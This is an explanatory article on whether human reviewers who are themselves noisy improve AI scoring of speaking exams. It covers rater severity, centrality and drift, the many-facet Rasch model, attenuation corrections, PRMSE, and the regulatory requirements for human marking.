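# Does human review improve AI judgments when the reviewers are noisy? Evidence from speaking exams

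## What human review is for, and what counts as an improvement

In human review, a person checks an AI system's judgment and can confirm or change it. Hospitals, banks and exam boards use forms of human review, usually assuming that the person is right when the two disagree. Speaking exams can be used to test that assumption because researchers have measured disagreement among human examiners for decades, and AI now does much of the scoring.

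Suppose an AI gives a candidate's spoken answer 3 out of 5, and a reviewer listens to the recording and changes the score to 4. The exam board records this as a correction, but it doesn't know whether the new score is more accurate, because spoken answers have no answer key. The reviewer may have caught a mistake, or may be a generous marker who would give a 4 to most answers of that standard.

### How a speaking exam produces a score

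In a speaking exam, candidates do a few short tasks, such as reading a passage aloud, answering questions on familiar topics, talking for a minute or two on a set subject, or having a conversation with an examiner. A rater (exam boards usually say "examiner" or "marker") listens live or to a recording and scores the performance against a rubric, a written description of what speech sounds like at each level, or band. Many rubrics describe fluency, pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar separately. The rater picks the band that fits best, and the board combines the scores across criteria and tasks into a result.

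A marker only has to match a one-word answer to the mark scheme, as Williamson (2026) explains in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Choosing the best-fitting band takes judgment, because the marker has to weigh several qualities at once, and a candidate can be strong on one and weak on another. Boards train raters on sample performances before live scoring starts, but raters still disagree.

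Most AI scorers learn from those same human scores. Developers collect a large set of recordings that raters have scored and turn each one into measurements, such as speech rate, pause length and the words that speech-recognition software picks out. They then fit a model that predicts the human score from the measurements. In *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human*, Xu describes how Cambridge's English-language exams division built a writing scorer from tens of thousands of marked scripts, then a speaking scorer the same way. Speaking was harder because a candidate's accent or a poor recording can cause errors. One vocabulary measure compares the pairs of neighbouring words in an answer with the pairs that learners at each level tend to use, so a candidate who sounds like upper-band learners gets an upper-band score. Xu calls this "doppelganger" logic and points out that it works poorly for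 humour, wordplay and metaphor, where language is most individual. IELTS, the English-language test, similarly reports that automated scorers do well on speech rate, long pauses and reading aloud, but are less reliable on turn-taking, argument and implied meaning.

Some newer systems skip this training. Their developers give a general-purpose language model the rubric and ask it for a score. Such a system cannot pick up bias from a board's past marking, though it may be biased by its own training data. Williamson notes that it may give the same response different scores.

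A scorer trained on the scores of many raters learns mostly what those raters have in common. Much of what was peculiar to one rater on one occasion averages out, but the errors that most raters make in the same direction remain.

### The true score and the ways to miss it

Comparing two scores with the truth requires a definition of truth that does not depend on any single rater. The true score of a performance is the average score it would get from very many qualified raters. If a thousand raters scored the answer above and their scores averaged 3.4, its true score would be about 3.4. No board collects a thousand ratings, so in practice people estimate the true score. IELTS recommends comparing automated scorers with a "gold standard" from double or multiple marking by certified examiners. A board can also treat its most senior examiner's mark as definitive, but Williamson would then speak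 of "agreement" with that examiner rather than "accuracy", because an expert's opinion on an essay or a speech is not an objectively correct answer.

A single rater's score differs from the true score for reasons that a simple sum can separate:

score = true score + the rater's steady tendency + random error

Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than other raters, and leniency is the opposite. A rater who averages 0.4 points below colleagues on the same recordings is severe by 0.4 points. Drift is a change in a rater's severity or consistency over hours, sessions or years. For example, a rater might score 0.1 points below colleagues in the morning and 0.5 below by late afternoon. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, the trade body for digital assessment, lists fatigue, inconsistency and marker drift among the well-understood problems of human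 marking. Random error is what remains after accounting for severity and every other steady tendency, as when a rater gives the same recording 3 on Monday and 4 on Thursday for no identifiable reason.

Shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. If most raters mark down an unfamiliar accent that ordinary listeners follow easily, the average score will be too low even with a thousand raters. Averaging more raters shrinks random error and balances severe raters against lenient ones, but it does not reduce shared bias, so the true score, as defined, includes that bias. A reviewer who ignored the accent and scored the speech fairly would move the result away from the true score, and any measurement that uses the true score as its target would record this as harm.

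Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between performances and not from error:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

If true scores in a group of candidates have a variance of 0.8 and rater error adds 0.2, reliability is 0.8 ÷ 1.0, or 0.8. If the same raters score a class of advanced students whose true scores have a variance of only 0.2, reliability falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, because the candidates are more alike, even though rater error is unchanged. A reliability figure therefore describes a set of scores and cannot be carried over to a rater in a different exam. It also does not reveal bias that all the raters share. If they are equally harsh on everyone, reliability does not change, and if they are all harsh on one accent, the resulting gap between candidates counts as a real difference.

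### The standard for improvement

Human review improves a scoring process if the final scores are closer to the true scores than the AI's own scores would have been. Write T for a performance's true score, A for the AI's score and F for the final score after review. Review helps when, across many performances,

average of (F − T)² < average of (A − T)²

Squaring the distance is the usual convention. It makes one four-point mistake count as much as sixteen one-point mistakes.

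In the opening case, the reviewer's change from 3 to 4 helped if the true score was above 3.5 and did harm if it was below. With a true score of 3.4, the AI was off by 0.4 and the reviewer by 0.6. The two scores alone aren't enough to determine whether the true score was above or below 3.5. That takes further ratings from people who have seen neither score, on a sample large enough for their own errors to average out. It also takes a record of the AI's original score, so a board that overwrites that score when a reviewer changes it loses the baseline for comparison.

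Review improves the AI's scores only if the AI with a reviewer is more accurate than the AI alone. People often defend review by instead comparing the AI and reviewer together with human raters working alone. That comparison can help the board decide whether to use AI at all, but not whether to add a reviewer. Suppose the average squared error is 0.6 for unaided raters, 0.3 for the AI and 0.4 for the AI with a reviewer. The AI with a reviewer is more accurate than the unaided raters, but the reviewer has made the AI's scores worse.

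A count of corrections is even weaker evidence. If a reviewer changes 200 of 1,000 AI scores, moving 90 closer to the true score and 110 away from it by the same amount, the scores become less accurate overall. A reviewer who is severe by a full point would make hundreds of corrections even if the AI made no mistakes. A low count is just as hard to interpret, because the AI may be very good or the reviewer may be agreeing without listening. The second explanation is plausible, since Williamson cites research suggesting that people can be worse at checking work than at doing it, particularly when most of the work is right and the process lets them skip the thinking the original task required.

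Xu argues that hybrid marking improves the exam because it combines two different judgments. It may well do so, but a second judgment has its own severity, drift and random error, and the exam improves only if the gain from what the reviewer notices outweighs them.

### Reasons for a human that do not depend on average accuracy

Some scoring failures are rare but serious. Candidates try to trick automated scorers with repetitive language, irrelevant material or text copied from the question. A scorer may also misjudge speakers whose backgrounds were uncommon in its training data. IELTS describes separate detection systems that flag such unusual responses for trained examiners. A person who catches these cases improves accuracy on them, but average accuracy across all responses may barely change.

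Suppose an AI scores every recording correctly except one in a thousand, a memorised speech that deserves 0 and gets 4. A reviewer corrects all of these errors but also moves one in every hundred correct scores by a full point. Review then raises the average absolute error from 0.004 to about 0.010 but lowers the average squared error from 0.016 to about 0.010, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Whether review counts as an improvement can therefore depend on how much worse a large error is considered than a small one, and whoever sets up the process has to decide that beforehand.

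Accountability is a separate reason for human review. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes high-stakes qualifications as a social contract, in which students currently expect trained people who understand the subject to mark their work. Williamson reports an argument by the assessment researcher Paul Newton that people tolerate random error in marking more readily than bias, because random error favours nobody. On that view, an exam board might reasonably accept somewhat noisier scores to protect against systematic unfairness, but it should describe this as a gain in fairness rather than accuracy.

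Candidates in England can challenge a mark and ask for a review. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Ofqual is concerned that an AI's explanation of a mark may be unreliable, hard to interpret or missing. People cannot give complete and faithful accounts of how they reach decisions either, as Williamson acknowledges, but a human marker can understand the answer and defend the mark. Williamson also lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of reducing human marking. An exam board that lost this expertise would struggle to judge its next AI scorer.

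Each of these reasons can justify employing reviewers even if their changes don't improve average accuracy. None requires reviewers to routinely change 3s to 4s. An appeals process needs a qualified person when a candidate complains, and protection against rare failures needs someone to listen to unusual recordings.

The law is a further reason for human review. In September 2023 Ofqual told every exam board it regulates that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) gave two grounds. The rules require a human judgment in marking decisions, and bias, inaccuracy or opacity in AI marking could make results unfair. The first ground rests on the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. AI may still support human marking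 or check its quality. Ofqual updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 but described its regulatory approach as unchanged, according to the announcement reproduced by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that education is among the high-risk uses. The Act's list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which covers an AI that scores a school's or university's speaking exam. The design duty does not apply until 2 December 2027,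 because an amendment in July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Neither the ban on sole AI marking nor Article 14 of the AI Act requires the human's changes to bring scores closer to the truth, though both sets of rules address accuracy elsewhere. Ofqual's general conditions require assessors to apply marking criteria accurately and consistently, whoever the assessor is, and Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the AI system itself. Williamson treats how much human involvement is enough as an open regulatory question, and cites a legal argument that when a person approves an AI's decision without scrutiny, the AI is still the decision-maker. That argument applies to reviewers who do too little. A reviewer who listens to every recording and overrides the AI in good faith could satisfy both regulators and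 still make the scores less accurate.

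## How much speaking examiners differ, and how to measure it

Before an exam board lets reviewers overrule an AI, it needs to know how severe and how steady they are, and how large their random error is. It can't learn this from ordinary marking records. If examiner A's candidates average 3.1 out of 5 and examiner B's average 3.5, A may be more severe or may have had weaker candidates, and marking more separate candidates won't show which.

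### Overlapping ratings

To separate the two explanations, both examiners have to score some of the same performances independently. Say they both score 40 recordings, and A averages 3.0 and B averages 3.3. The candidates are the same, so the 0.3 gap is an estimate of the difference in severity, and the remaining 0.1 of the original gap would come from the candidates. If the difference between A's and B's scores varies across recordings with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.8 ÷ √40, or about 0.13, and a gap of 0.3 is fairly clear. With ten recordings, the standard error would be about 0.25, and the same gap could easily be chance.

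The board can compare two raters who scored none of the same recordings, as long as a chain of shared recordings links them. If raters A and B scored some of the same recordings, and so did B and C, the board can compare A with C by adding the difference between A and B to the difference between B and C. Researchers call a set of ratings "connected" when such chains link all the raters. If the raters fall into two groups with no recording in common, the board can't tell whether one group gave lower scores because its raters were more severe or because its candidates were weaker.

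Youn (2018), in *Rater variability across examinees and rating criteria in paired speaking assessment*, linked the raters by having all 12 score the same 30 candidates and dividing the other 72 among them. Eckes (2005), in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, relied on routine double marking, in which two raters independently scored each candidate. Boards can manage with less double marking than this. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, cite simulations by Stafford and colleagues in which analysts could still identify most of the severe raters when only 5% of candidates had two scores. If the raters also work as reviewers, they should score the shared recordings without seeing the AI's scores. Otherwise, the comparison will mix their severity with their willingness to defer to the AI.

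### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing averages works for two raters and one task, but real exams have dozens of raters, tasks of unequal difficulty, and candidates who each meet only one or two raters. Researchers usually analyse scores from such exams with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates candidate ability, task difficulty and rater severity together. A facet is any part of the exam that affects scores systematically, according to a chapter by Eckes in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009).

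The model describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring scores, k and the score just below it:

ln(probability of k ÷ probability of k − 1) = θ − β − α − τ

Here θ is the candidate's ability, β is the task's difficulty, α is the rater's severity, and τ is the threshold for k, meaning how hard it is to get k instead of the score below. The left-hand side is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of getting the higher score. The four quantities on the right are also measured in logits, the unit of log-odds, so one more logit of severity lowers a candidate's chances exactly as much as one less logit of ability.

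A candidate on the threshold between 3 and 4 has θ − β − τ = 0, so a rater of average severity (α = 0) is equally likely to give either score. For a rater one logit more severe than average, the log-odds of a 4 are −1, the odds are e⁻¹ or about 0.37 to 1, and the probability is 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or 0.27. For a rater one logit more lenient than average, the odds are about 2.72 to 1 and the probability is 0.73. (Both probabilities ignore scores other than 3 and 4.) If an AI has given this candidate a 3 and a reviewer then scores the recording independently, the result depends heavily on which reviewer is assigned.

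The same two raters differ much less on a candidate far from the threshold. If θ − β − τ equals 3, the severe rater gives the higher score with probability 0.88 and the lenient one with probability 0.98. Severity therefore distorts scores most at the borderlines, where reviewers are also most likely to disagree with an AI.

Once the analyst has estimated each rater's severity, the model can correct for it. A candidate's "fair score" is the score the model predicts from a rater of average severity. Eckes describes two candidates who both averaged 4.50 in a writing exam. Two of the most lenient raters, with severities of −1.67 and −2.08 logits, scored the first candidate, whose fair score was 4.03. The second candidate's fair score was 4.85. The exam's cut-off for its top level was 4.50, so the correction moved the first candidate down a level.

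Average rater severity is zero only because the analyst sets it to zero. The model estimates each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so fair scores still include any bias that the whole group shares.

### Consistency and reliability

A severe rater can be perfectly consistent. To check consistency, analysts compare a rater's actual scores with those the model predicts after allowing for that rater's severity. They divide each difference by the scatter the model predicts, square it, and average the results. The average should be close to 1. A value of 1.5 means the rater's scores vary 50% more than predicted, and a value well below 1 means they are suspiciously predictable. The "outfit" statistic is the plain average, which one very unexpected score can inflate. "Infit" gives more weight to the ratings that carry the most information about the rater, and it responds more to many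 smaller surprises. Analysts commonly accept values between 0.5 and 1.5, or between 0.7 and 1.3 for a stricter check.

Studies usually report the spread in severity, which is the distance in logits between the most severe and most lenient raters. Many also report a "separation reliability". A value near 1 means that the raters reliably differ in severity, though it is easily misread as good agreement.

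Reliability in the ordinary sense depends partly on how many raters contribute to a score. Averaging n raters leaves the variance of true scores alone and divides the variance of random error by n. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of n raters = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. If r is 0.5, two raters have a reliability of 0.67 and four have 0.80. Rudner (1992), in *Reducing Errors Due to the Use of Judges*, compares adding raters to adding questions to a test. The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and make independent errors.

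High reliability or correlation can hide large differences in severity. If one rater scores every candidate exactly one band lower than another does, the correlation between their scores is 1, though they never give the same score. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes says the standard practice is to train raters, calculate an index of agreement and show that it is high enough. He argues that this is often inadequate. A board choosing reviewers also needs estimates of their severity.

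### Severity among licensed examiners

Eckes analysed the April 2002 sitting of the TestDaF, an exam for foreign students who want to enter German universities. In the speaking section, 1,348 candidates responded to recorded prompts, and 31 raters scored their responses on nine tasks. Raters started with the hardest tasks and skipped the easier ones if the candidate had already reached the top level. All 31 were experienced teachers or specialists in German as a foreign language. They had met strict selection criteria, trained on detailed scoring guidelines and worked under regular monitoring.

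The raters' severity still spread over 2.85 logits, more than a fifth of the spread in candidates' ability. If the harshest and most lenient raters were equally far from the average, a candidate on the threshold between two scores would have a 19% chance of getting the higher score from the harshest rater and an 81% chance from the most lenient. Most raters applied their own standard consistently, with infit between 0.7 and 1.3 for 30 of the 31 and outfit in the same range for 28.

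These differences affected results even though every candidate had two raters. When Eckes replaced the observed scores with fair scores, 231 candidates (17.1%) moved to a different level, 208 of them upwards. This shows how often a result that decides university entry could depend on which raters a candidate happened to get. The 231 changes are not proven mistakes, though, because the fair scores depend on the model and nobody checked them against a larger panel. Eckes found no bias by candidates' sex in the raters as a group.

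The TestDaF raters are not unusual. In Youn's study the 12 raters ranged from −1.64 to 1.75 logits, a spread of 3.39, and all had good infit. They were English teachers with little experience of formal exams, and Youn trained each of them individually for the study. Eckes also cites Hoyt and Kerns's meta-analysis of 79 studies from many fields. On average, raters' severity and their reactions to particular people accounted for 37% of the variance in ratings, and for 49% when the rating required inference, as judging speech does.

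### Severity that depends on what the rater is scoring

Analysts who give a rater a single severity figure assume that the rater is equally strict about everything. They test this by looking for combinations, such as one rater and one task, in which the scores are higher or lower than expected from the rater's overall severity. They flag a combination when the gap is at least twice its standard error, which would happen by chance in about 5% of cases.

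| Study | Raters | Severity spread | Rater and candidate combinations flagged | Rater and task or criterion combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckes, speaking | 31 | 2.85 logits | 2.6% | 15.4% (tasks) |
| Eckes, writing | 29 | 4.26 logits | 3.6% | 37.9% (criteria) |
| Youn, paired speaking | 12 | 3.39 logits | 11% | 53% (criteria) |

The spreads come from separate analyses with different rating scales, so they are only roughly comparable.

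In Youn's study, candidates worked in pairs on two role-plays about a group project, and raters scored each person on five criteria. One rater was 1.18 logits more lenient than expected on clear, fluent delivery and 0.63 logits more severe than expected on giving suitable reasons when disagreeing. This rater was also the most severe of the 12 overall, so correcting for overall severity would have raised the delivery scores too much. Several other raters were also strict on one criterion and lenient on another. Youn suggests they may have been compensating, and notes that studies of writing exams have found the same pattern.

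Eckes and Youn both conclude that raters are less consistent across tasks or criteria than across candidates. Part of that difference comes from the number of ratings available. The TestDaF speaking data had nearly 60 ratings on average for each combination of rater and task, but only six or seven for each combination of rater and candidate, so an inconsistency of the same size was much easier to detect for tasks. In Youn's data, the largest gap for a single candidate was 3.84 logits, compared with 2.39 for a criterion. Raters may well react strongly to particular candidates, but a handful of ratings is too few to confirm it.

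Youn's raters were least predictable with weaker speakers. The analysis flagged 15% of combinations involving candidates in the lowest ability group, compared with about 5% in the highest. Short or unclear answers may give raters less evidence, or raters may change what they listen for. A reviewer who is reliable with good speakers may therefore be less reliable with weak ones.

### Overuse of the middle scores

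Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, a tendency researchers call centrality. On a five-point scale, such a rater gives 3s to many candidates who deserve 2s or 4s. Because the errors go in both directions, the rater's average severity can look normal. A reviewer with this tendency would lower an AI's correct 5s and raise its correct 1s.

Jin and Eckes simulated 25 raters with known degrees of centrality, the tendency to overuse the middle of the scale, and checked which statistics detected it. Many analysts had treated low infit as the warning sign, reasoning that a rater who keeps giving 3s is too predictable. In the simulations, this worked only when the scoring criteria were similar in difficulty. The correlation between infit and centrality was −0.71 with the smallest differences in difficulty, −0.04 with medium ones and 0.60 with the largest. Infit for the most central rater rose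 from 0.90 to 1.45 across the same conditions. When criteria differ a lot in difficulty, accurate scores should differ too, so a rater who gives 3s throughout departs from the model's predictions.

A different check, the correlation between a rater's errors and the model's expected scores, did well in every condition. A rater who overuses the middle gives strong candidates less than their expected scores and weak candidates more, so the correlation is negative. In those simulations, the strength of this correlation tracked centrality almost perfectly, at −0.98. Jin and Eckes also found a simpler measure useful: the standard deviation of the rater's scores, which is low when the scores bunch together. A board can calculate it in a spreadsheet, but the raters need to have scored representative samples of candidates, because a rater who happened to get 50 average speakers should give a lot of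 3s.

When Jin and Eckes reanalysed the 2002 TestDaF speaking scores, infit was again a poor guide. Raters' infit values on the four-category and three-category scales correlated at only 0.09, while the standard deviations of their scores correlated at 0.76. Centrality seems to affect candidates less than severity does. In earlier work on another speaking exam, Eckes and Jin found that allowing for centrality changed candidates' ranks by about three places on average. But rater training has done little to reduce centrality, and automated scorers can learn it. Jin and Eckes cite a 2018 study by Wind and colleagues in which an automated essay scorer reproduced the rater effects in its training data, including centrality.

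### Changes over hours and years

All these estimates describe raters during one period. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, looked at changes within a working day. They had 72 raters score about 14,000 responses from the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, under four schedules that differed in the length of the shift and of each unbroken session. Of these responses, 5,446 had a "true" score assigned in advance, so they could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive than those on longer ones. The best results came from a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. A board adding review should take fatigue into account, since reviewers may make errors at the end of a long marking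 day that they would not make in the morning.

Over longer periods, the severity of a whole group of raters can change. In *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) studied 45 rating sessions of the Finnish speaking test in Finland's National Certificates of Language Proficiency from 2009 to 2019, covering 104 raters and 59,899 candidates. As a group, the raters became somewhat more lenient. The lead examiner, the habits of the rater community, and whether raters trained and rated on site or remotely could all influence the scoring. In a companion paper on the same data, *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal* (2024), they report that raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and that those who skipped sessions were more likely to become inconsistent.

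Group drift is harder to detect than individual drift. If an analyst sets average severity to zero in each session and the raters as a group become more lenient, the candidates will appear to have improved. To distinguish leniency from real improvement, the exam board needs a fixed reference, such as old recordings that current raters rescore without knowing they are old.

A rater's severity relative to the group can change from year to year. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, which made it difficult, though not impossible, to predict one year's figures from another's. Eckes, however, cites a study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in which differences in severity persisted in groups of raters over three years. Groups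 therefore seem to keep having severe and lenient raters, though which raters are severe or lenient can change.

### How much a single rating is worth

Most exams collect one or two ratings per performance, too few to show directly how far a rater is from the true score. The ICNALE Global Rating Archives (Ishikawa, 2024), a research collection of English speech and writing by learners in Asia, have far more ratings per performance. In total, 160 raters with varied first languages, home regions and occupations assessed 140 speeches and 140 essays. About 80 trained raters scored each speech, which was the first 90 seconds of a role-play about a part-time job, from 0 to 10 on ten criteria.

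Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used the full set of ratings to work out a human benchmark for an AI scorer. For fluency, the average correlation between two raters was 0.39. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37, and that of the 80-rater average was 0.98. The Spearman-Brown formula connects the last two figures and fills in the values between them:

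| Raters averaged | Reliability for fluency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 0.98 |

With a reliability of 0.37, the error variance in one rater's scores is about 1.7 times the variance of the true scores. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take seven such raters, and reaching 0.9 would take sixteen. These figures leave out differences in severity, because the same raters scored all the speeches and a rater who was harsh on everyone did not change the ranking. In an exam where different candidates meet different raters, those differences would add further error.

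Individual raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with the consensus, higher than their average correlation with one another. This is expected because both raters contribute errors when two are compared, while the consensus of 80 has very little random error. Raters also varied a great deal. The median correlation with the consensus was 0.73, well above the average, so a minority of very poor raters pulled the average down. The best rater reached 0.88. A process that relied on that rater would be quite different from one that used whoever was available.

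These reviewers were not operational examiners, so a board should not assume that its own staff are this unreliable. Examiners who pass a selection process, train on one rubric and use it every week would probably agree more. The clips were also only 90 seconds long, whereas exam results usually combine several tasks, which averages out some of the error. The figures also depend on how much these speakers varied in ability. The archive is better evidence about reviewers an organisation might recruit at short notice, with a rubric and some training but no record of accurate scoring.

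Raters' confidence is unlikely to show which of them are better. *Beyond literacy and competency* compares 12,118 ratings by 23 raters of writing in the Finnish National Certificates with the raters' reports of their own uncertainty. Even very experienced raters felt unsure about some ratings, and uncertainty was unrelated to how severe or consistent a rater was. The study covers only 23 raters, and writing rather than speaking, but it doesn't support settling disagreements in favor of the more confident rater.

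### What training and adjustment remove

Training can reduce some large differences between raters quickly. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained people scored 112 speech samples from TOEFL candidates. The raters' backgrounds and attitudes partly explained about 20% of the variance in their scores, and the strongest predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker of English. A short online course greatly reduced these influences among a subsample of very severe and very lenient raters, at least in the short run.

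A less encouraging result comes from *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment* (2022), in which 164 Malaysian teachers each scored six candidates. Their scoring differed with their rating and teaching experience, but not with whether they had attended official rater training. The teachers were not randomly assigned to training, so those who attended may have differed in other ways. The paper's literature review lists *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (Davis, 2016) among the studies in which training improved ratings. Davis had 20 experienced teachers score TOEFL responses before training and in three sessions afterwards.

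Examiners still differ after training, as the TestDaF raters show. Eckes lists several earlier studies that found the same, including Lumley and McNamara (1995). Personal feedback might correct more specific habits. Wigglesworth (1993), in *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, showed raters of an oral test where they had been unexpectedly strict or lenient, then had them rate again. According to Youn, bias on one rating category fell afterwards, but a later study by Knoch found that such feedback helped only some raters.

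McNamara concluded in 1996, in a passage Eckes quotes, that training should aim to make each rater consistent, and that the exam should accept stable differences in severity and compensate for them. After the 2002 results, the TestDaF Institute put more weight on consistency in training and awarded levels based on fair scores.

The gain from adjusting for severity depends on how much of the error comes from severity. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.4 points and their random errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average squared error of one score is 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.52. Perfect adjustment removes the 0.16 and leaves 0.36. Averaging two unadjusted raters halves the total to 0.26, so in this case adding a second rater reduces error more than perfectly adjusting the first. Doing both reduces the error to 0.18.

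Adjusting for a rater's overall severity does not correct other habits, such as being strict on grammar but generous on pronunciation, or giving too many 3s. Larger statistical models can adjust for some of these habits if each rater has scored enough performances. None of these adjustments removes random error or bias that raters share.

An adjustment can also go out of date. A rater who was 0.4 points severe last year may be 0.1 points lenient this year. If the board still adds 0.4 to this rater's scores, they will be 0.5 points too high on average instead of 0.1.

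## Judging an AI scorer against imperfect human scores

An exam board also needs to know how accurate the AI is, and it usually has only human scores to compare the AI's scores with. Counting every difference between them as the AI's error makes a good AI scorer look much worse than it is, because human scores contain errors too.

### How rater error lowers the correlation

Suppose a rater's score is the true score plus random error, and the error has nothing to do with the AI's score. The error spreads the rater's scores out without making them rise or fall with the AI's, so it weakens the correlation between the two. Statisticians call this attenuation, and its size depends only on the rater's reliability:

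correlation of AI with rater = correlation of AI with true score × √reliability

To undo the attenuation, the board divides the observed correlation by √reliability. It uses the square root because a correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of each set of scores, and √reliability is the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the rater's scores.

The effect is large in the ICNALE archive, where about 80 people rated each speech. Uehara built a fluency scorer that correlated 0.82 with the average of those ratings. The average has a reliability of 0.98, so the scorer's correlation with the true score is about 0.82 ÷ √0.98, or 0.83. A single rater's reliability is only 0.37, so the same scorer would correlate about 0.83 × √0.37, or 0.50, with one typical rater. Even a perfect scorer would reach only 0.61. The formula is an approximation here because Uehara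 used rank correlations. A developer with one rating per speech would see a correlation of about 0.50 and might abandon a good scorer.

### Estimating error against the true score

Correlation also misses steady errors of severity, in an AI as in a human rater. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend a measure that counts such errors and also allows for the raters' own. PRMSE stands for proportional reduction in mean squared error:

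PRMSE = 1 − (average of (A − T)² ÷ variance of T)

As before, A is the AI's score and T is the true score. A PRMSE of 1 means the AI gives every performance its true score, and 0 means its scores are no more accurate than giving every performance the average score.

Nobody knows T for any particular recording, but a board can estimate both parts of the fraction if two randomly chosen raters independently score some of the recordings. Both raters heard the same performance, so any difference between their scores is error. The difference contains the errors of two raters, so the board halves the average squared difference to get the error variance of one:

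error variance = average of (H₁ − H₂)² ÷ 2

H₁ and H₂ are the two human scores. If the board pairs raters at random, this figure includes differences in severity as well as random error.

Suppose the squared difference between two raters averages 0.8, which gives an error variance of 0.4 per rater. If single human scores have a variance of 1.0, the true scores have a variance of 1.0 − 0.4, or 0.6. The squared difference between the AI and a single rater averages 0.55, but 0.4 of that is the rater's error, so the AI's average squared error is 0.15. Its PRMSE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.6, or 0.75. One rater's PRMSE, calculated the same way, is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.33. Without the adjustment, the board would compare 0.55 with 1.0 and conclude that the AI explains only 45% of the variance in scores.

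Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. They created 10,000 responses and four groups of raters, 200 raters in all. Scores from raters in the same group correlated at 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 or 0.80, depending on the group. They evaluated one scoring system, which explained 80% of the variance in true scores, against pairs of raters from each group. Its average correlation with the mean of two raters was 0.69 in the least reliable group and 0.86 in the most reliable. The uncorrected share of variance explained (R²) ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

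Developers often try to allow for poor human scores by comparing human-AI agreement with human-human agreement. When Loukina and colleagues evaluated systems against raters of different quality in the simulation, this comparison ranked some almost perfect systems below mediocre ones, but PRMSE put the systems in the right order.

The board doesn't have to score every response twice, because the number of double-scored responses matters, not their share of the total. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With only 100 double-scored responses and unreliable raters, some estimates came out near 1.6 on a measure with a maximum of 1. The double-scored responses also need to be a random sample, scored by many different raters. If one severe rater supplied most of the scores, the calculation would count that rater's severity as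 part of the true score.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) applies PRMSE to graders built on generative AI and suggests comparing the AI's PRMSE with a second human rater's. A measure that reflects severity is especially useful for these graders, because a general-purpose language model working from a rubric may apply a different standard from the board's, whereas an AI trained on the board's past scores learns its average standard. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports an audit of 12 language-model scorers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. The most severe and most lenient scorers were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On a set of American school essays, the spread was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained humans differed by about 1%. A board can correct a stable difference by adding a constant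 to the AI's scores, but it must first measure the difference, which a correlation doesn't show.

### Benchmarks for a perfect scorer and a human-like one

Many developers say their AI has reached human level when it agrees with human scores as well as two humans agree with each other. That benchmark is often too easy. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derived two better ones for the common case in which developers compare the AI with the average of two raters:

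highest correlation for a perfect scorer = √R₂

highest correlation for a scorer as good as one human = √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ is the reliability of one rater, and R₂ is the reliability of the two-rater average. The first formula is the attenuation formula for a scorer that correlates perfectly with the true score. The second is for a scorer with as much random error as one human rater. The scorer's error multiplies the correlation by √R₁, and the error remaining in the two-rater average multiplies it by √R₂.

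If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67. A perfect scorer would correlate 0.82 with that average, and a scorer exactly as noisy as one human would correlate 0.58. Two humans would correlate only 0.50 with each other. The human-like scorer seems to beat the humans because it is compared with an average, which is less noisy than the single rating each human is compared with.

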